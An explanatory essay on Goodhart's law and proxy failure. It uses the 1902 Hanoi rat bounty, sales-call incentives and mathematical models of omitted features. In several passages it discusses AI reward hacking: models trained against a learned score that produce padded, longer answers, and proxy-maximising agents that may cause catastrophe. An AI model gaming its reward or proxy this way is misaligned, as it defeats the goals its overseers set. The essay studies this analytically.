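# The two conditions for proxy failure: feedback on the proxy, and routes to it that bypass the goal

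## The two conditions, explained through the Hanoi rat bounty of 1902

Proxy failure happens when a measure becomes a worse guide to the goal it stands for because rewards or survival depend on the measure. A school system that pays teachers by test scores may get higher scores without much more learning. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation in 1979, which writers on education tend to cite as Campbell's law.

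Both laws came from institutions where people notice a target and work out how to hit it with little effort. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that the same mechanism also operates in mate choice, the brain and machine learning, where it requires no intent. According to the paper, a pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever two conditions hold. The proxy must have consequences for whoever or whatever it measures, and the system must contain many ways of raising the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Both conditions are easy to see in the paper's opening example, a bounty on rats in French colonial Hanoi, although the story is less well documented than most retellings suggest.

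### The bounty and its records

Michael Vann, a historian at Sacramento State University, first published the story in a journal article in 2003 and later turned it into a graphic history. The French seized Hanoi in the 1880s and rebuilt it, adding running water and modern sewers to their own quarter in the 1890s. Brown rats that had arrived on ships and trains from China settled in the sewers, where they had no predators. French residents began reporting rats climbing out of their toilets. Bubonic plague was spreading from southern China along the same transport lines, and researchers had recently identified rat fleas as its carrier, so the city's health officials decided to kill the rats.

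The Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt rats underground and went on strike. The city offered anyone a bounty for each dead rat, then switched to paying about one cent per tail because officials did not want thousands of corpses delivered to city hall. People turned in thousands of tails. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails just outside the city. They then found that villagers on the outskirts were farming rats for the bounty and that smugglers were bringing rats to Hanoi from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. The city eventually turned to harsher health measures, including quarantine, burning sick people's belongings and seizing the bodies of the dead.

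The daily counts of rats killed come from a file that Michael Vann found in the colonial archive at Aix-en-Provence. According to *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), he was bored with papers on taxes and road-building and called up a file on the destruction of animals in the city. It held between 100 and 120 sheets of daily totals for Hanoi's urban districts, running from about March or April 1902 to July. The totals began at around 500 a day and climbed into the thousands. *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (Franceschini), a later conversation with Vann, gives the rest of the series. Days of 7,000 to 14,000 kills were common and one day passed 20,000, then the numbers dropped to a few hundred, a few dozen and finally none. Nothing in the file explained the rise or the fall. Vann pieced together the bounty, the tails and the farms from other archival papers, memoirs and medical records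 that he found in France and Hanoi over many years.

The daily totals are therefore the most reliable part of the story, but they measure only the proxy. Vann has described no matching count of living rats. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, also based on an interview with him, reports a peak of 20,114 rats on June 12 and adds that the hunt could not keep up with breeding, because one pair can produce 35 to 70 offspring a year. That is a reasonable estimate from breeding rates, but nobody counted the rats in the sewers before and after the hunt to check it.

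The retellings also disagree about the order of events. In Saigoneer's version, hired squads made the record kill in June, and the city opened the tail bounty to the public only afterwards, when it saw that the squads were losing. Franceschini dates the bounty to April. If the public bounty began after mid-June, three months of it would run into September, well past the last sheet in the file, and the famous totals mostly record the squads' kills before the farms started. If it began in April, officials discovered the farms at about the time the totals fell to zero, and the totals may have fallen only because the city had stopped paying. The totals cannot show how many of the tails were fraudulent under either dating.

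The story's popular ending needs particular caution. John and colleagues write that when the scheme closed, people set their worthless rats free in the city and the rat population surged. Vann mentions no such release when he retells the episode to Gilbert or to Saigoneer. He does describe people cutting off rats' tails and letting the rats go, but they did this while the bounty was still running, so that the rats could breed.

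### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

John and colleagues describe every case of proxy failure with four terms. The regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback to others; in Hanoi this was the colonial administration. The goal is what the regulator wants, here fewer rats. The agents are the targets of the feedback, here the people who collected the bounty. The proxy is the agents' output that the regulator uses in place of the goal, here rat corpses at first and later tails.

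None of the four has to be a person or have a mind. When a peahen mates with the showiest male, she is the regulator, the peacocks are the agents and their plumage is the proxy. Biologists attribute the goal of healthy offspring to her because she chooses as if she sought it, though she need not be aware of any goal. An agent can be entirely passive, such as a trait or a pattern of connections in the brain that becomes more common when it scores well on the proxy. By definition, though, an agent must have more than one way of producing the proxy, since otherwise feedback could not favor one way over another.

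The roles also depend on the level of analysis. Hanoi's health officials wanted fewer rats because they wanted less plague, so the rat population was itself a proxy for plague. Even a bounty that nobody cheated could have cleared the sewers of rats and still failed to prevent plague, if infected people had brought the disease into the city by train. John and colleagues allow for such nesting, with an agent at one level acting as regulator of the level below. For the rest of the Hanoi example, the goal is fewer rats in the city.

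### Feedback and complexity

The first condition John and colleagues list is regulatory feedback, which means that the regulator must reward or select agents based on the proxy. If the city had counted dead rats without paying for them, villagers would have had no reason to keep rats in pens, and the count might have remained a fair guide to how the hunt was going. John and colleagues note that many writers expect the pressure on a proxy to grow with the stakes, though in Hanoi one cent a tail was evidently enough to make villagers keep rats.

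Their other condition is that the system be "sufficiently complex", meaning that many causal pathways lead to the proxy partly independently of the goal, or to the goal partly independently of the proxy. This does not depend on how many parts the system has. A large machine in which only one action could raise the proxy would not meet the condition, but a scheme as simple as paying cash for rat tails does, because there are several ways to get a tail. John and colleagues also expect more complex systems to contain more such pathways, a hypothesis that they say "remains to be rigorously tested".

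The paper's causal diagram has arrows running to the proxy and the goal from three kinds of action. Shared routes (c2) raise both, bypass routes (c3) raise only the proxy, and unmeasured routes (c1) raise only the goal. A regulator that makes the proxy a target hopes to encourage shared routes, but the feedback rewards bypass routes at the same rate and doesn't reward unmeasured ones. Effort therefore tends to move towards bypass routes, and some of it may be taken from unmeasured work.

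The reported actions in Hanoi fit the diagram as follows. The last row is hypothetical.

| Action | Effect on tails delivered | Effect on rats in Hanoi | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a city rat and handing in its tail | More | Fewer | Shared |
| Cutting off the tail and letting the rat go | More | No reduction, and the rat can still breed | Bypass |
| Smuggling in rats from elsewhere in Tonkin | More | None at best; more if live ones escape | Bypass |
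| Breeding rats for their tails | More | More, if animals escape or their owners let them go | Bypass, harmful to the goal |
| Screening the sewer pipes | None | Fewer | Unmeasured |

Most bypass routes only waste money and effort that could have gone into hunting, whereas breeding adds to the rats the city wanted to get rid of. John and colleagues acknowledge that their diagram is too simple here and say that a proper diagram of Hanoi would need an inhibiting arrow from the proxy to the goal. It would be more exact to draw that arrow from the breeding itself, because the damage comes from the live rats people keep to produce tails, not from the tails they hand in.

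Shared routes were open to everyone throughout, and some people presumably kept catching city rats. But a catcher had to climb into sewage after animals that might carry plague, and he earned the same cent as someone who bred rats in a pen. John and colleagues observe that actions which serve only the proxy often seem to be easier for agents than actions which also serve the goal, and they cite Vann's study as an example. The pattern has exceptions. If rats had been expensive to feed and easy to catch, the same bounty might have worked quite well.

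The city made the problem worse by changing the scheme in two ways. People could already breed rats for money under the corpse bounty, but each payment required a dead rat. Once a tail was enough, people could cut it off and release the animal to breed, which created a new bypass route. Opening the scheme to the public then brought in people with resources that a sewer squad lacked, such as land outside the city and contacts in other provinces. Officials had good administrative reasons for both changes, since they wanted to keep corpses out of city hall and to get more hunters than they could hire.

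### Why the city did not simply reward the goal

John and colleagues think regulators can very rarely reward the goal itself, which in Hanoi would have meant paying for fewer rats instead of more tails. They give three reasons.

Goals are often hard to observe. In 1902, officials could not feasibly keep a running count of the rats under a city. Even with a perfect count, they would not have known whom to pay, because the size of the population depends on everyone's efforts together. If they had shared out a monthly bonus based on the fall in total numbers, any one resident could have stayed at home while the neighbours hunted and received nearly the same sum. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Tails avoided both problems because a clerk could count them and pay the person who brought them in.

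Regulators also struggle to predict how people will respond to a reward. Officials in Hanoi chose tails because, before the bounty, a loose tail usually meant a dead rat. To choose a measure that would stay accurate, they would have had to foresee everything people might do once tails were worth money. John and colleagues compare this foresight to that of Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that can calculate every future state of the world. Regulators choose proxies based on circumstances they have already seen, and the reward then changes those circumstances. In Hanoi, people began farming rats for their tails only after the bounty was introduced.

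The third reason is that a regulator has to choose. To pick the better of any two options consistently, it must be able to rank them all, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Ranked options can be given scores, so the regulator behaves as though it were following a single number, even if nobody has written it down. That number may condense a great deal of information, as a school's overall rating does. John and colleagues concede that some goals, particularly social ones, do not allow this kind of ranking at all.

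The argument from choice is weaker than the other two, or at least it proves something different. It explains why regulators end up with a single score, but not why that score should be a poor one, since a score that tracked the goal exactly would rank options just as consistently. The score is imperfect because regulators can observe and predict only so much. Choice matters because the resulting errors all end up in one score, and agents then have only that score to raise.

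### Pressure, divergence and harm

The fact that people had a reason to cheat does not by itself show that the bounty caused more rats to be bred than killed. That conclusion depends on further claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that there is pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal. This follows from the payment rule and the available routes to payment, so we can establish it without counting rats. In Hanoi it is beyond serious doubt.

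A stronger claim is that the proxy did diverge from the goal. John and colleagues hold that divergence follows only when nothing counterbalances or constrains the pressure. In some systems agents raise the proxy and the regulator raises its requirement to match, as when schools inflate grades and colleges ask for higher ones. Grades rise, but the ranking of applicants may stay informative. In biology, some signals have a direct causal link to the quality they advertise, so an animal cannot fake them. Selection can also act on the regulator. For example, a firm that pays bonuses for useless work may lose out to competitors. Sometimes the scheme collapses before the gap widens further, and John and colleagues put Hanoi in this group.

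If a proxy that fails confirms the pressure, and a proxy that holds up reveals a constraint, no observation can count against this version of the theory. It is testable only when a researcher names the constraint beforehand or shows that removing it makes the proxy worse. This is a minor problem for Hanoi, because the tailless rats and the farms are direct evidence that the proxy diverged from the goal. The extent of the divergence is unknown, because nobody knows what share of the tails came from farms, from smugglers or from rats still running loose.

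The strongest claim is harmful over-optimisation, meaning that the goal itself gets worse while the proxy improves. A hypothetical week shows how this differs from mere divergence. Suppose the city pays for 1,000 tails, 600 from rats killed in Hanoi and 400 from farmed rats. The proxy overstates the kill by two thirds, so the city overpays, but it still has 600 fewer rats. Now suppose 700 farmed rats also escape into the streets. The scheme has then done harm, because Hanoi ends the week with 100 more rats than it would have had without the bounty.

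Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious because they had spent so much money and the number of rats in Hanoi was rising as a result. His account is evidence that officials believed the bounty was increasing the number of rats. But the rats had a new sewer system to themselves and no predators, so they might have multiplied even without the bounty, and without a census it is hard to separate the two explanations. It is plausible that the bounty made the problem worse, but the evidence only supports the claim that the proxy diverged from the goal.

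### The bounty as a colonial episode

Economists and business journalists took up the bounty as a lesson in bad incentives. Vann's 2003 article instead used the rat campaign to explore the limits of state power in a colonial city, and his account of the episode still differs from theirs. He told Franceschini that he had not heard the term "perverse incentives" until the producers of the radio show Freakonomics called him in 2012. On the show, he lobbied for "rat effect" to replace "cobra effect", the usual name for such cases, which comes from the story of a British bounty on snakes in Delhi.

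Vann told Franceschini that roughly 90 percent of Hanoi's population lived on a third of the land, in a quarter with gutter drains instead of proper sewers. Most residents there fetched water from public fountains, while French villas had flush toilets. The sewers where the rats lived served the colonists, and so, to a large extent, did the campaign against the rats. The men officials asked to hunt the rats had refused. When the authorities turned to harsher measures, they burned the homes of Vietnamese plague victims and took away bodies that families needed for funeral rites. French households with plague did not lose their houses, Vann told Saigoneer. In this context, the tail trade was a way for people with little power to take money from a government they had not chosen. Vann described it to Gilbert as the Vietnamese resisting colonialism.

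On this reading, it is misleading to say that the city picked the wrong measure. A better one, such as whole adult corpses stamped by a district inspector, would have prevented one trick but left the relationship between the city and its residents unchanged, so people would still have had every reason to look for another. Calling the scheme a failure also reflects the administration's point of view, since a village that sold tails to the French might well have thought it a success.

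The objection doesn't change the causal diagram. Whatever one thinks of French rule, tails earned money, there were several routes to getting them, and some of those routes didn't involve killing any of Hanoi's rats. People who bred rats would have handed in the same tails whether they wanted to spite the French or buy food. The surviving evidence can't settle why they did it. Vietnamese sources on the episode are scarce, and Vann had to use police reports and nationalist poems to work out what residents felt.

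The objection does make the case look less typical. John and colleagues treat whatever else agents care about as a constraint on their pursuit of the proxy. A teacher who wants her pupils to learn will accept somewhat lower test scores for that, which keeps the proxy closer to the goal. The people of Hanoi had some interest in avoiding plague, but they had no say in the campaign and good reason to resent the government that ran it, so this constraint was probably unusually weak. Where agents share the regulator's goal, the same two conditions may make the proxy diverge from the goal more slowly, or by less, than the rat story suggests.

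## Why complex systems offer routes to the proxy that bypass the goal

People in Hanoi could get a rat's tail in several ways, most of which did nothing to clear the city of rats. John and colleagues suspect that complex systems are generally like this. They argue that the more causal pathways a system contains, the more likely it is that some lead to the proxy but bypass the goal. They support this claim with a chain of considerations, some much stronger than others, and do not claim to have proved it.

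In one of the paper's examples, a company wants sales revenue, but its sales department rewards staff for the number of telephone calls they make. A salesperson can raise the count by ringing more potential customers, which should bring in some extra sales. She can also raise it by keeping every call short, even when a few more minutes would have closed a deal.

### Why more routes should mean more bypass routes

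The argument starts with the claim that as the number of pathways grows, the best action for the proxy is less likely to also be the best action for the goal. With two ways of working, the one that produces more calls may well produce more revenue too, but with a hundred, a single way of working would have to beat ninety-nine others on both counts. That is unlikely unless calls and revenue are almost the same thing. The claim is hard to dispute but rather weak, because a way of working that came first for calls and third for revenue would still suit the company well.

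A regulator could tolerate bypass routes if it could foresee them and refuse to count them. The officials in Hanoi could not, and John and colleagues think such foresight gets harder as systems become more complex. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties of building AI systems that are part of the world they act on, gives a reason in principle, which is that anything inside an environment is smaller than the environment and so cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of the whole. Likewise, a sales manager who stops counting calls of less than two minutes closes one route, but staff can then keep an uninterested customer talking until the two minutes are up.

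Bypass routes are also often easier than routes that serve both the proxy and the goal, as they were in Hanoi. An agent who cares only about the proxy can pick the easiest route of all, whereas an agent who also insists on serving the goal can pick only from the shared routes. The easiest route overall is never harder than the easiest shared route, and it is usually easier. But new complexity can add routes of both kinds. A customer database that suggests whom to ring next adds a shared route, and it may raise the call count with less effort than hanging up early does. The argument therefore holds only if bypass routes multiply faster than shared ones. That seems likely in a sales office, where far more has to go right for a sale than for a call to count. John and colleagues give no general reason why it should hold everywhere.

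Agents then have to find the easier routes. People look for them on purpose, but John and colleagues argue that random sampling or mutation will also find them eventually. For example, sales staff might never think about the number of calls they make and just differ in their habits. If the department keeps the half with the most calls each year and replaces the rest, brisk callers will gradually make up more of the staff without anyone planning it.

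A bypass route does no damage if the scheme ends before anyone finds it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI agents, shows that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about a catastrophe unless the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits to specify. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with only a modest number of bits leaves things better than before. The pressure on a proxy therefore depends on which routes agents can find, so a complex system may be fairly safe if its agents are poor at finding them.

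John and colleagues add that the search leads to situations the regulator had little experience of when it chose the proxy, because rewarding the proxy steers the system towards unusually high values of it. Before the department rewarded calls, hardly anyone made 200 a day, so the company had no record of how 200 calls a day affect revenue.

### Ten actions and a hundred

A small calculation shows how much follows from the number of routes alone. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

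Suppose every action has one effect on the proxy and one on the goal, where zero means no change. Across actions, both effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Agents take whichever action does most for the proxy. If the correlation is ρ, an action with proxy effect *p* has an expected goal effect of ρ*p*. Write *m* for the expected largest value among *n* independent draws from the distribution. Then:

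- the best goal effect available is, on average, *m*
- the goal effect of the proxy-best action is, on average, ρ × *m*

The value of *m* is about 1.54 for ten actions and 2.51 for a hundred. The table shows rounded figures and includes a row for a thousand actions.

| Actions available | Best goal effect available | Goal effect of the proxy-best action | Shortfall | Chance that the proxy-best action lowers the goal |
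|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 3% |

In this model, more routes lead to more divergence but not to harm. The shortfall grows with the number of actions, as John and colleagues would predict, but the goal also rises on every line, and the risk that the agents' favourite action does damage falls from one in five to about one in thirty. Agents deliver half of what was possible at every size because the correlation is one half.

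With the same numbers, a measure can become less useful even though its relationship to the goal stays the same. The correlation is 0.5 across all actions but only about 0.23 among the tenth with the highest proxy effects, because these actions all score well and the small differences between them are mostly noise. A company that compares only its busiest callers will learn little about which of them bring in money.

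The calculation holds the correlation at 0.5 as the list of actions grows. John and colleagues would probably object, because adding pathways that the proxy and the goal do not share should lower the correlation. An action's proxy effect can be written as *S + B* and its goal effect as *S + U*, where *S* comes through shared routes, *B* through bypass routes and *U* through unmeasured ones. If the three parts are independent and have equal variance, the correlation is 0.5. If *B* and *U* each have three times the variance of *S*, it drops to 0.25. On the same scale as before, the action with the highest proxy effect out of a hundred then yields only 0.63 of goal, which is less than the best of ten yielded at the higher correlation.

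The break-even point is a correlation of about 0.31. Below that, moving from ten actions to a hundred leaves the regulator worse off, because the new bypass routes outweigh the benefit of having more to choose from. The average effect on the goal is still positive as long as the correlation is positive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly argues that a positive correlation does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target, but that stronger optimisation does not make every proxy harmful. Harm requires further assumptions, such as errors with far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses that case mathematically.

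### Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms

Agents in the calculation choose from a list they cannot change. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published a classification of Goodhart's law that goes further. Its four mechanisms are regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. John and colleagues relate these mechanisms to their own theory in an appendix, and each can also be understood in terms of routes.

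The table shows regressional Goodhart. When the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, the actions with the highest proxy values tend to fall short on the goal. With a hundred actions, the top-scoring one has a proxy effect of 2.51, of which on average half comes through shared routes and half through bypass routes. Even when nobody has cheated, a manager who treats that score as a measure of the goal will overestimate how much the action helps.

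Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation "pushes you outside the range where the correlation exists", a phrase John and colleagues take from Demski and Garrabrant. Forty sales calls a day may well sell more than twenty, but 300 leave no time for anyone to buy anything. The same action can therefore be a shared route up to a point and a bypass route beyond it.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but not because the proxy causes the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that intervening on one may therefore fail to affect the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against a learned score, gives the example of answer length. Suppose being informative makes answers both longer and better. A scoring model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting by its score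 will then produce longer answers that are no better. Padding bypasses the goal by adding length without information, so length was a decent guide to quality only while few answers contained padding.

In adversarial Goodhart, agents with their own aims respond to the regulator's use of the proxy, as the rat farmers outside Hanoi did. Such agents can open up routes to the proxy that nobody was using when the regulator chose it.

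In a commentary published alongside John and colleagues' theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Moldoveanu argues that proxies fail because agents are usually more sophisticated than regulators about the task. Agents see more of the task, spend more time on it and think harder about it. In their reply, John and colleagues agree that this is often true, but they insist that proxies also fail where the agents are passive and have no sophistication.

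John and colleagues would like to reduce the four mechanisms to one. They see regressional and extremal Goodhart as problems of inference, since a search can move into a region where the proxy is a poor guide without anything in the world changing. They see causal and adversarial Goodhart as problems of control, where somebody's actions alter the proxy or the goal. But once a regulator acts on a faulty inference, the inference also has causal effects. They also call the causal and adversarial mechanisms "functionally equivalent", because the two differ only in how the proxy gets optimised.

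All four mechanisms involve bypass routes, but they do not all respond to the same remedy, which matters to a regulator. Regressional error can be corrected from past data. If the correlation is known to be 0.5, the manager can halve the winner's score and will be right on average. The same discount is useless against a rat farm, because the past data come from a time when nobody was farming rats.

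### Measuring complexity before the proxy fails

The link between complexity and proxy failure is hard to test because "sufficiently complex" has no measure. Without one, people may call a system complex only because its proxy failed, which would make the second condition untestable. John and colleagues also concede that existing formal theories of proxy failure are specific to their fields, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the general mechanism would look like.

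Counting routes would not solve the problem, because the count depends on how finely the observer divides behaviour. Talking faster, skipping the greeting and hanging up early could be three routes or one. The calculation's results depend on both the number of actions and how closely their effects on the proxy and the goal correlate, so measuring that correlation may work better. A company could let its branches work as they like for a year, record the calls and revenue that go with different habits, and then start to reward calls. If the theory is right, revenue should fall furthest below its potential in branches where calls and revenue were only loosely related before the rewards began.

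A test of this kind would miss any route that staff invent after the rewards begin. It also requires a goal that can eventually be measured, such as a company's revenue. For harder cases, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, argues that the gap between proxy and goal can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. It also argues that nobody can tell beforehand how large the gap will become, because the true goal has no mathematical expression to compare the proxy with. If that is correct for complicated human preferences, people will still have to infer complexity in those cases after the fact.

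Even a good measure of complexity would not predict failure by itself, because agents may not use the bypass routes open to them. Burns's commentary discusses a rule of thumb from emergency medicine, in which doctors answer a short list of simple questions instead of the hard question of whether a patient is having a heart attack. A doctor could easily record false answers but has little reason to, because doctors already want to diagnose heart attacks correctly. John and colleagues accept the point and recommend relying on such motives where they exist, but note that some jobs will not get done without external rewards.

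### Drift without feedback

A proxy can also deteriorate when no rewards depend on it. Suppose customers stop answering calls from numbers they don't recognise. Each call now predicts less revenue, although the staff work just as before. John and colleagues argue that even random change in a complex environment should tend to weaken the link between proxy and goal. That is plausible, because regulators usually adopt a measure when it is working well, and most changes to something that works well make it worse.

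Complexity alone is therefore enough to spoil a measure, given time. Feedback steers the changes by rewarding whichever one raises the proxy with the least effort. In a real scheme, the effects of complexity and feedback can look alike. If calls predict revenue less well two years after the company began rewarding them, the rewards may be responsible, or the customers may have changed. Comparison with a branch that counts calls without rewarding them would help to separate these explanations. If the measure deteriorates just as much there, feedback is probably not the cause.

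In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues distinguish open proxy failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimisation process, from closed proxy failure, in which the proxy gets worse because agents optimise it. Their original definition covered only closed failure, but John and colleagues named both because so many commentators had used the term more loosely. Drift caused by changing customers would count as open failure.

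The distinction matters in practice because relying more on the proxy may still help when failure is open, but tends to make matters worse when it is closed. John and colleagues apply it to Szocik's criticism of quotas as a proxy for ending racism and sexism. Szocik points out that quotas in some Western institutions do nothing for millions of women elsewhere. John and colleagues class this as open failure and reply that, if anything, it is a reason to use quotas more widely. They take his other worries, such as that quotas create an illusion of success, more seriously as possible closed failures.

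Some cases can count as either open or closed failure, depending on how one describes the goal. Higgins and colleagues complain that psychologists routinely accept test scores without enough evidence that the scores measure the trait in question. John and colleagues count this as open failure if the goal is to understand the trait, because the trait is hard to observe. They count it as closed failure if the goal is to communicate valid findings, because competition for journal space favours scores that are easy to report.

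### Objections from control theory and evolutionary biology

In his commentary, Pernu thinks that words like "goal" and "agent" are misleading in a theory meant to cover unthinking systems. He would prefer the language of adaptive control, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system under uncertain or changing conditions. On this view, proxy failure involves two adaptive systems, a controller that adjusts its target and the target, which adjusts in response. Whether the outcome is a failure depends on whose viewpoint one takes, and Pernu would judge it from the viewpoint of the larger system that contains both.

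The complexity argument depends on whose goal is meant, because a route can bypass one goal and serve another. Short calls bypass the company's goal of revenue but serve a salesperson's goal of finishing by five. John and colleagues agree that every diagnosis of proxy failure presupposes a choice of regulator, goal and agent, but they don't think the larger system's goal should always take priority. When a market raises profits by selling people addictive products, they think the individual buyers' goals should come first. They add that an adaptive controller needs a target state, which is also a goal.

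The reply is fair, but it leaves the analyst free to choose the goal. Anyone testing the complexity argument therefore has to specify the goal before looking for routes that bypass it. Otherwise they could turn a success into a failure by changing the goal, even though the facts stayed the same.

Bartlett objects to the theory's "selectionist bent", arguing that selection can keep variants that do well and remove those that do badly, but cannot create them. He also says that John and colleagues do not clearly distinguish natural selection from a person's choice of action. A person can act now for a later benefit, whereas natural selection depends only on how well something works at present.

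John and colleagues reply that they meant to point out a functional equivalence between the two processes that explains why proxies fail in both settings, not to equate them. They defend their claim that selection at a higher level sets a hard limit on failure below it, as bankruptcy does for companies. This reply doesn't fully answer Bartlett's point, which challenges the idea that blind variation finds bypass routes sooner or later. A villager near Hanoi could build a pen and feed rats for weeks before selling any tails. Evolution involves no such planning, so it is more likely to find routes whose early stages already improve fitness or at least reduce it very little. The claim that search will find bypass routes is therefore safer for agents who plan than for passive ones.

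### Repairs that add routes

A regulator that cannot close every bypass route can use more measures. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues recommend a varied set of proxies that the regulator keeps reappraising. If the regulator in the earlier calculation averages four measures that share the component *S* but have independent bypass components, each varying as much as *S*, the correlation with the goal rises from 0.5 to 0.63. The action with the highest proxy score out of a hundred then yields 1.59 of the goal instead of 1.25. The gain disappears if a single bypass raises all four measures.

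John and colleagues accept that diverse proxies can reduce the risk of proxy failure or slow it, but say agents can still learn to raise the single score behind any consistent ranking. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, like Sacco, avoid this conclusion by dropping the assumption that rankings are consistent. If people have one internal signal for fluids and another for carbohydrates, and the two rank foods differently, there may be no single score behind their choices. In their reply, John and colleagues cite reinforcement-learning research in which agents with several parallel goals, not all compatible, coped better with changing environments. This research weakens their earlier argument that a regulator must rely on one number because it has to choose.

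Haig suggests making the routes that bypass the goal harder to find. The more explicit a teacher's criteria are, the easier they are for students to exploit, and students may try harder to do excellent work when they don't know how the teacher will judge it. But then nobody can easily check whether the judgement was fair.

John and colleagues argue that when a regulator changes a measure or adds a new one, agents gain new ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal, which leads to further rules. They call this cycle the proxy treadmill and think it helps to explain why bureaucracies keep growing more complicated. If they are right, complexity is partly a result of earlier proxy failures as well as a cause of later ones. In that case, a survey that found more proxy failure in more complex organisations would not show which came first.

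## Mathematical conditions under which raising the proxy lowers the goal

In the calculation with ten and a hundred actions, agents who pursued the proxy gave up part of the possible gain, but the goal still rose on average. For the goal to fall, the proxy, the available actions or the reward must meet some further condition. In some mathematical models, the proxy leaves out something valuable that competes with what it includes. In others, the proxy contains rare but enormous errors. Economists usually let the regulator choose the reward, and ask how strong it should be when agents will spend part of their effort on actions that don't help the goal.

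### Features that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of features that a person values. They had in mind a designer who gives a robot an incomplete objective, but the same mathematics fits a ministry that sets targets for schools. The assumptions are:

- The goal depends on every feature and rises when any one of them rises.
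- The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those.
- Every feature uses up a limited budget, so agents cannot raise all of them for ever.
- Every feature has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The agent keeps raising the proxy, within the budget, until it can go no higher.

Their basic theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted feature ends at its floor. The proof is that if an omitted feature were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed budget to increase a feature that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

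The model meets both of John and colleagues' conditions. Feedback is the agent's unlimited pursuit of the proxy, and complexity is the existence of at least one feature that the proxy omits. The agent never fakes anything. Everything the proxy counts is worth having, and the harm comes entirely from what the agent gives up to get more of it. The model is therefore closer to the case of a teacher who drops music to make time for mathematics than to that of a villager who breeds rats.

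Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the goal is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the agent ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. A site that began with 1 of revenue, 3 of engagement, 6 of diversity and 7 of well-being would therefore fall from 17 to 14.1. In the paper's own simulation, the goal rises at first, levels off and then drops, whichever two features the proxy includes.

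The theorem depends heavily on its assumption about the budget, which implies that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources for the proxy, when often it doesn't. Pupils need sleep to do well in tests, so a school that maximises scores has no reason to cut their sleep to the minimum, even though no test measures it. The theorem applies only to omitted features that compete with the proxy, not to those that help produce it. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also records a concern about how far the results apply to real settings.

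Reaching the floor isn't necessarily a disaster either, since some floors are tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of the goal, the set of states that are within budget and reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either over budget or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this pattern, because each extra unit of a feature adds less value or uses more of the budget than the last. Under compactness, optimizing any proxy that omits a feature of the goal will eventually push the goal below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

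### Neth's objections and a worked example

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, and *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simple example. It has two features, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. The goal is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and neither feature can be negative. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before.

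The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each feature and a goal value of 6.64. An agent that maximises the proxy ends at about (4.25, 0), where the goal value is 4.25. The table shows an agent that starts at (3, 3) and reduces *y* only when it has to.

| Proxy (*x*) | Omitted feature (*y*) | Goal (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
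| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The agent first uses the unused part of the budget, which lets it raise *x* without lowering *y*. After that, it can raise *x* only by lowering *y*, and each further increase in *x* requires a larger reduction in *y*. Gaining the last 0.05 of *x* lowers *y* by 0.70.

Now suppose the agent starts at (2, 2), where the goal is 4. More of the budget is unspent, so the agent can raise *x* to 4 without lowering *y*, which brings the goal to 6. It then trades *y* away and finishes at the same corner, with a goal of 4.25. The goal falls throughout this second stage, but the regulator still ends slightly better off than at the start.

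Neth uses this second starting point to argue that compactness is too weak a condition. The example satisfies compactness, but maximising the proxy is still better than doing nothing, because *y* cannot fall below zero. If the floor on *y* were −10, the agent would give up ten more units of *y* to gain another 0.07 of *x*, and the goal would end at about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is correct about what would happen with a floor that low, but it doesn't establish whether real floors are low enough.

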